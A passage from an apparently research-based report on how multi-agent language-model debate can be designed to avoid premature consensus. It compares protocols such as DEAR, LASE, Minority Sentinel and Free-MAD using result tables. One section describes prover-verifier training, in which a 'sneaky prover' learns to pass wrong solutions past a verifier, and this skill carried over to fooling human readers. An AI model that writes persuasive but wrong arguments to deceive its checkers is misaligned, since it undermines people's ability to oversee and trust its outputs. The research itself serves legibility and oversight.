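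They claim only that the Lean version doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the work, thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. This matters most to mathematicians who want to reuse a step from the manuscript, because the Lean proof may not support that step.

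Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, because some ambiguities depend on problems that no computer can solve. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still compare a particular manuscript with its Lean version. The comparison is slow. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid this work, because someone then has to check the new translation.

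### Training models to write checkable arguments

If a result has no formal proof, someone has to read the argument, which may be very hard to follow. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes an expert who opened one of the October manuscripts on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. When asked about the release for the article, GPT-5.6 Sol called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". That verdict is hard to use without knowing how often the model rejects sound proofs of that kind.

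Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. Their method has three roles:

- A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
- A sneaky prover earns rewards for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

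In each round of training, the sneaky prover finds weaknesses in the verifier, the verifier learns to resist them, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the improved verifier can still recognise as correct. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier harder to fool.

People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so practice at fooling a small model carried over to fooling people. Readers can therefore safely rely on clear writing only if they know that the model learned to write clearly for right answers and not for wrong ones. Training the verifier also requires problems with known answers, which limits the method to subjects that have many such problems.

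Training for clarity can reduce accuracy, because a model may avoid a correct method that the verifier can't follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two tasks. One model solves the problem and doesn't change during training, while another learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it. Accuracy didn't fall in the experiments, and the solutions appeared easier to follow, though the researchers had not yet measured this with human readers on a large scale. The rewriting model must be faithful to the solution it receives, or it could repair or replace the argument, as the Lean translations did.

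### Forecasts and value judgements

No proof or test can show in advance whether a forecast is right. If agents agree that a law has a 70 per cent chance of passing, the vote won't settle whether their forecast was good either, because laws correctly given a 70 per cent chance still fail about three times in ten. The agents' record over many forecasts is more informative. Events they call 70 per cent likely should happen about 70 per cent of the time, a property called calibration.

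Calibration is a weak test on its own. In a city where it rains on 30 per cent of days, an agent that forecasts a 30 per cent chance every day is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), also reward forecasts that distinguish wet days from dry ones. Scoring agents on past events is quicker than waiting for new ones, but the outcomes may be in a model's training data.

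An operator can also test whether forecasts are consistent before the outcomes are known. If a group gives a law a 40 per cent chance of passing by June and a 30 per cent chance of passing by December, at least one figure is wrong, because a law that passes by June has also passed by December. Forecasts can easily pass this test and still be poor.

No later event shows which value judgement was right, so comparing the agents' reasons is more useful for these judgements than for factual questions. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) considers agents that decide whether a website should keep or remove a post. Each agent has its own values and gives a decision, its reasoning and a confidence score. The system compares the reasoning as well as the decisions.

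Suppose two agents vote to keep a post that gives health advice. One thinks people should be free to publish bad advice, and the other thinks the advice is harmless. If a medical source showed that the advice was dangerous, only the second agent would have reason to change its vote. A moderator who saw only the votes wouldn't know that the agreement depended on a fact that someone could look up.

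## Which protocols keep agents from agreeing too soon?

An agent has to be willing to change its answer to be corrected, but it adds nothing to the group if it always adopts its peers' answer. A good protocol has to prevent corruptions (right answers changed to wrong ones) without preventing corrections (wrong answers changed to right ones), so a fair test counts both. In the invented example below, the first majority vote among three agents is right on 70 of 100 questions.

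| What happens next | Wrong votes corrected | Right votes corrupted | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent ever yields | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Ordinary debate | 12 | 10 | 72 |
| Debate among stubborn agents | 4 | 2 | 72 |
| Debate among selective agents | 11 | 3 | 78 |
| A larger vote with the debate's compute | 7 | 3 | 74 |

Stubborn agents end with the same score as ordinary ones, even though stubbornness cuts corruptions from ten to two. Counting only corruptions would therefore exaggerate the benefit of stubbornness. Comparing a debate only with the first vote can also mislead. Ordinary debate gains two points over that vote, but using the same compute to collect more first answers would have gained four. Only the selective agents beat this larger vote.

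### Hiding who wrote what

The easiest precaution is to have every agent commit to an answer before it reads any other. The basic protocol already does this, and Banerjee recommended it for the first people to choose in his model. But once the program shares the answers, each agent can count how many peers gave each one. Leaving out a running tally prevents this only if each agent also reads just one or two peers' answers.

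*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) hides the labels that tell an agent which response is its own and which is a peer's. In the model behind their martingale result, each response adds 1 to the weight of its answer. Here, the amount can depend on the label. Suppose an agent with a weight of 3 on Rio and 2 on Brasília has answered Rio, and its only peer has answered Brasília. If both responses add 1, the agent answers Rio again with probability 4/7. If the peer's response adds 3 because of its label, the probability falls to 4/9, although the agent has read the same arguments.

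When copies of one model disagree, neither side's answer should be more persuasive to them on average. Without labels showing whose answer is whose, an agent should therefore adopt its peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own, and any shift that the labels cause is a bias. Choi and colleagues measured this in groups of five agents that each read one peer's response. On medical questions with labels, Qwen2.5-32B agents that disagreed with their peer adopted its answer 80.0 per cent of the time and kept their own 19.2 per cent of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 per cent.

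Labels shifted agents towards the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B. Removing the labels still left an imbalance of 11 to 16 points in three of the 20 combinations.

For Qwen2.5-32B on medicine, anonymity cut the rate of corruption by 64.3 per cent and the rate of correction by 14.9 per cent. The same reductions would leave ordinary debate in the invented example with about ten corrections and four corruptions, and raise its score from 72 to nearly 77. The Qwen result is one of the more favourable, but corruption also fell more than correction in most of the others.

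The direction of the bias is less certain. Batra and colleagues found that agents give extra weight to text labelled as their own, whereas here the peer's label usually carried more weight. Both studies included Llama 3.1-8B, and differences between the prompts may explain the conflict. If so, a designer can't predict which way labels will bias a given system, which is a reason to remove them.

Anonymity has a drawback when some agents are better informed or more reliable than others. An agent that has read a document the others lack, or that has a good record on similar questions, deserves more weight, but the others can't give it that weight if they can't identify its messages.

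### Choosing who reads whom

A designer can also control which responses each agent reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to make this choice in every round. Their system, DEAR, uses a text encoder to measure how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are. The encoder turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The controller uses these similarities to decide which peers each agent will read next. A second controller sets how randomly each agent picks its words. Training rewards both controllers when the group's final answer is right and leaves the language models unchanged.

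One of their examples is a physics question about how many loops a diagram contains, given a formula with the factor $1/(4\pi)^6$. Each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$, so the answer is three. One agent said three and the other two said six. The controller let the agent that was right reconsider without seeing the majority's answers, while the other two could still read its response. One of those two worked out the factor for a single loop, found its mistake and switched to three. The last agent switched to three a round later.

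Wu and colleagues compared DEAR with ordinary debate in groups of three Qwen3-8B agents. The table shows how often the only correct agent gave in to a wrong majority, and how often the only wrong agent joined a correct majority.

| Test | Gave in to a wrong majority: debate | DEAR | Joined a right majority: debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 43.3% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 84.2% |
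| Harder mathematics | 51.4% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 82.5% |
| Science | 22.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 94.5% |
| Common misconceptions | 41.7% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 86.7% |

With the controller, agents resisted wrong majorities more and followed right ones more, so it didn't just make them stubborn. Neither change affects the vote directly, because the majority's answer stays the same in both cases. The vote improves only when members of a wrong majority switch to the minority's right answer, as in the physics example. Protecting the lone agent helps by keeping its answer in the discussion long enough for others to switch.

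A simpler arrangement lets one agent decide the final answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* proposes LASE, a system in which a leader first answers alone. If the model gave high probabilities to the words of its final answer, the system stops there. Otherwise, one peer argues against the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader's confidence is still low, it reads a response from a supporting peer, and then possibly one from an expert. The leader reads only one peer at a time, so it never faces a majority.

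Skipping discussion when the leader is confident saves a lot of computation, because most questions need no discussion. On one set of school mathematics problems, LASE with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used about 400 tokens per question, while ordinary debate used about 5,600. The method depends on the leader's confidence being a good guide to whether its answer is right. On harder mathematics, the system's confidence measure did help separate right answers from wrong ones. Answers that scored at least 0.99 were right 85.5 per cent of the time, and those below 0.50 were right 50.9 per cent of the time. But about one in seven of the most confident answers was still wrong, and peers cannot correct these errors if discussion is skipped.

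### Protecting a minority that is right

A majority vote discards a right answer held by only one agent, even if that agent keeps it throughout the debate. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked when a system should overturn the vote. They had three agents from different companies, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The agents ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those. The table compares the results that three rules would give on the split questions.

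| Rule | Right overturns | Wrong overturns | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier, not a language model. It estimates how likely the minority is to be right, using 22 features of the debate such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority introduced new arguments. GPT-4o supplies eight of these features by grading the reasoning, but the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them. When GPT-4o decided on its own, it found more of the correct minorities but lost accuracy because it also overturned so many correct majorities.

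The gain is probably somewhat smaller than 1.7 points, because He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each test using the same predictions on which they reported the result. The best single cut-off for all six tests gave a gain of 1.1 points. They measured the gain relative to the vote after the debate, so it doesn't show whether debating and then overturning that vote beats a vote on the first answers.

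The classifier did best on school mathematics, where it overturned 11 votes and was right each time. In mathematics, a minority can point to the step where the majority miscalculated, which is close to what Laughlin called demonstrability. On a test that asks what a pronoun refers to, the classifier's confidence was high enough to overturn only one vote.

No rule of this kind can recover a right answer that every agent has abandoned. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 per cent, because no agent ended with the right answer on the other 15.7 per cent of questions.

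*Free-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) scores answers over the whole debate instead of only the last round, and it doesn't aim for consensus. An answer earns points whenever an agent gives it, with more for switching to it than for keeping it, and loses points when an agent abandons it. Later rounds count for less because agents have had more opportunity to conform by then. The agents' prompt also includes a warning that some peers may be adversaries and an instruction to change an answer only if it is clearly wrong.

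The table gives average accuracy on eight tests after one round of debate.

| | Vote in the last round | Score over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 54.1% | 61.4% |
| Prompt to resist the majority | 55.7% | 64.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the scoring. On tests of logic and knowledge, the scoring worked better with the ordinary prompt than with the prompt to resist, perhaps because agents that lack the relevant knowledge benefit from following others. On one mathematics test, the prompt to resist made weaker models too rigid to adopt correct answers.

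The scoring rule is based on the assumption that an agent that switches has found a better answer. But Hao and colleagues found that agents also change many answers that nobody has contradicted. The comparison was also weak, because Cui and colleagues tested their protocol only against other debates, in groups that combined an old 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with much stronger ones. A vote on the first answers might have recovered much of the same lost accuracy.

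### Dissent on request

If no agent disagrees, a designer can instruct one to do so. This agent's vote is not evidence of whether the group is right, because it would have disagreed either way, but its argument can still be useful if the other agents check it. The adversarial peer in LASE plays this role.

Research on people suggests that an assigned devil's advocate is less effective than someone who sincerely holds the minority view. In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two and found that the sincere dissenter prompted more original thinking. Among agents, assigned opposition has had little effect so far. Qian's secretly contrary committee members hardly changed how often their partners switched, and the agents that Yao and colleagues told to be troublemakers changed a pair's accuracy by a few points at most.

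### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

When counting answers, a system can also give more weight to a minority that knows why the majority is wrong. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find such minorities. Each person gives an answer and guesses how many others will give the same one. The method picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

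Suppose 60 per cent of a group says that Brasília was the capital of Brazil in 1955 and 40 per cent says Rio. Those who say Brasília expect 90 per cent to agree with them. Those who know about the move in 1960 also know that it is a common mistake, and expect 70 per cent to say Brasília. The average prediction for Brasília is

$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 70 = 82$$

per cent. Only 60 per cent actually said it, so Rio is the surprisingly popular answer, with 40 per cent instead of the predicted 18.

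The method uses people's predictions of one another's answers, so it doesn't depend on one side being more confident. But it fails when nobody in the group knows about the mistake, and agents may be no better at predicting their peers' answers than at estimating their own accuracy. Rui Ai and colleagues studied related ways of combining language models' answers in *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025).

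### Training agents to yield selectively

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), by Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal, trains the agents themselves to tell good persuasion from bad, whereas the remedies described above leave them unchanged. The researchers had pairs of small models discuss questions with known answers, and branched each conversation into several possible continuations from the same point. They then trained models to prefer the replies that accepted a right answer or resisted a wrong one.

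Training models only to resist bad persuasion, or only to accept good persuasion, made them worse at the other. A model that learns only to resist will also resist corrections. Models trained to do both did best on a mixture of good and bad persuasion, and they were also better partners in debate. Before the training, a team of a strong and a weak model could perform as well as the strong one or only as well as the weak one, depending on which spoke first. Afterwards the order mattered less, and the strong model more consistently raised the weak one's performance.

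Later work trains models in other skills. In *ACC-Debate* (2025), Andrew Estornell and colleagues trained one model to answer and another to criticise its answers, so the two learned to work as a team. Zhu and colleagues trained models to state their confidence, and Huang, Kwak and An trained them to resist persuasion.

All of these methods need questions with known answers. It is hard to test whether an agent that learned to yield selectively on trivia would also do so on a forecast or a policy question, because nobody can say at the time which changes of mind were corrections.

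### Which remedies beat a vote?

DEAR and LASE have faced the most demanding comparison, against a vote that uses about as many tokens or more. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then thousands of tokens per question. The vote uses 16 answers in the four DEAR rows and seven in the LASE row. The last row combines five separate runs of LASE by majority vote, which raises its token use to that of the ordinary vote.

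| Protocol, model and tests | Vote | Ordinary debate | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAR, Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6% (23.7) | 65.3% (33.5) | 72.3% (10.9) |
| DEAR, Qwen3-8B, other questions | 66.9% (11.9) | 65.5% (24.3) | 73.7% (7.6) |
| DEAR, GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 59.7% (11.1) | 56.9% (22.2) | 65.1% (11.1) |
| DEAR, GPT-4o-mini, other questions | 70.3% (9.3) | 69.6% (19.5) | 75.0% (8.4) |
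| LASE, Gemini 2.0 Flash, MATH-500 | 86.4% (5.2) | 74.8% (11.8) | 88.0% (5.4) |

LASE's lead is eight questions out of 500, which could be due to chance. With GPT-4.1-mini, a single run beat the vote on the same test by only 0.4 points, but it used about a quarter of the tokens. The main argument for LASE is therefore that it uses fewer tokens.

DEAR's leads are larger but uneven. The vote beat DEAR in two of four comparisons on the two tests whose training questions the controllers had learned from. Nearly all of the gain came from tests that were new to the controllers, the opposite of what one would expect from a trained system. On questions about common misconceptions, controllers trained on school mathematics scored 76.0 per cent and those trained on science questions scored 83.5, compared with 70.5 for the vote. With two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DEAR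 beat ordinary debate by 6.6 to 13.3 points on average, but Wu and colleagues didn't include a vote in those tests.

Several of these protocols depend on an estimate of confidence. LASE needs the probabilities of individual words, which some companies don't provide for their models. Zhu and colleagues' protocol relies on the agents' own confidence scores. DEAR instead uses how similar the agents' texts are, but similar texts can reflect shared knowledge or a shared mistake. The controller has to learn from labelled questions which of these is more likely.

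Every gain in the table was reported by the team that designed the protocol, and results for earlier protocols suggest caution. Wu and colleagues also tested four improved versions of debate published by other researchers, including CortexDebate, which uses confidence to choose who reads whom. They compared these with two plain votes, one among three agents and one over 16 answers from a single agent. For both models, on both mathematics and other questions, the better vote had a higher average than every published method for which they report an average. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, so these results could understate how well the older protocols work. The table includes no comparable test of DEAR or LASE by another team.
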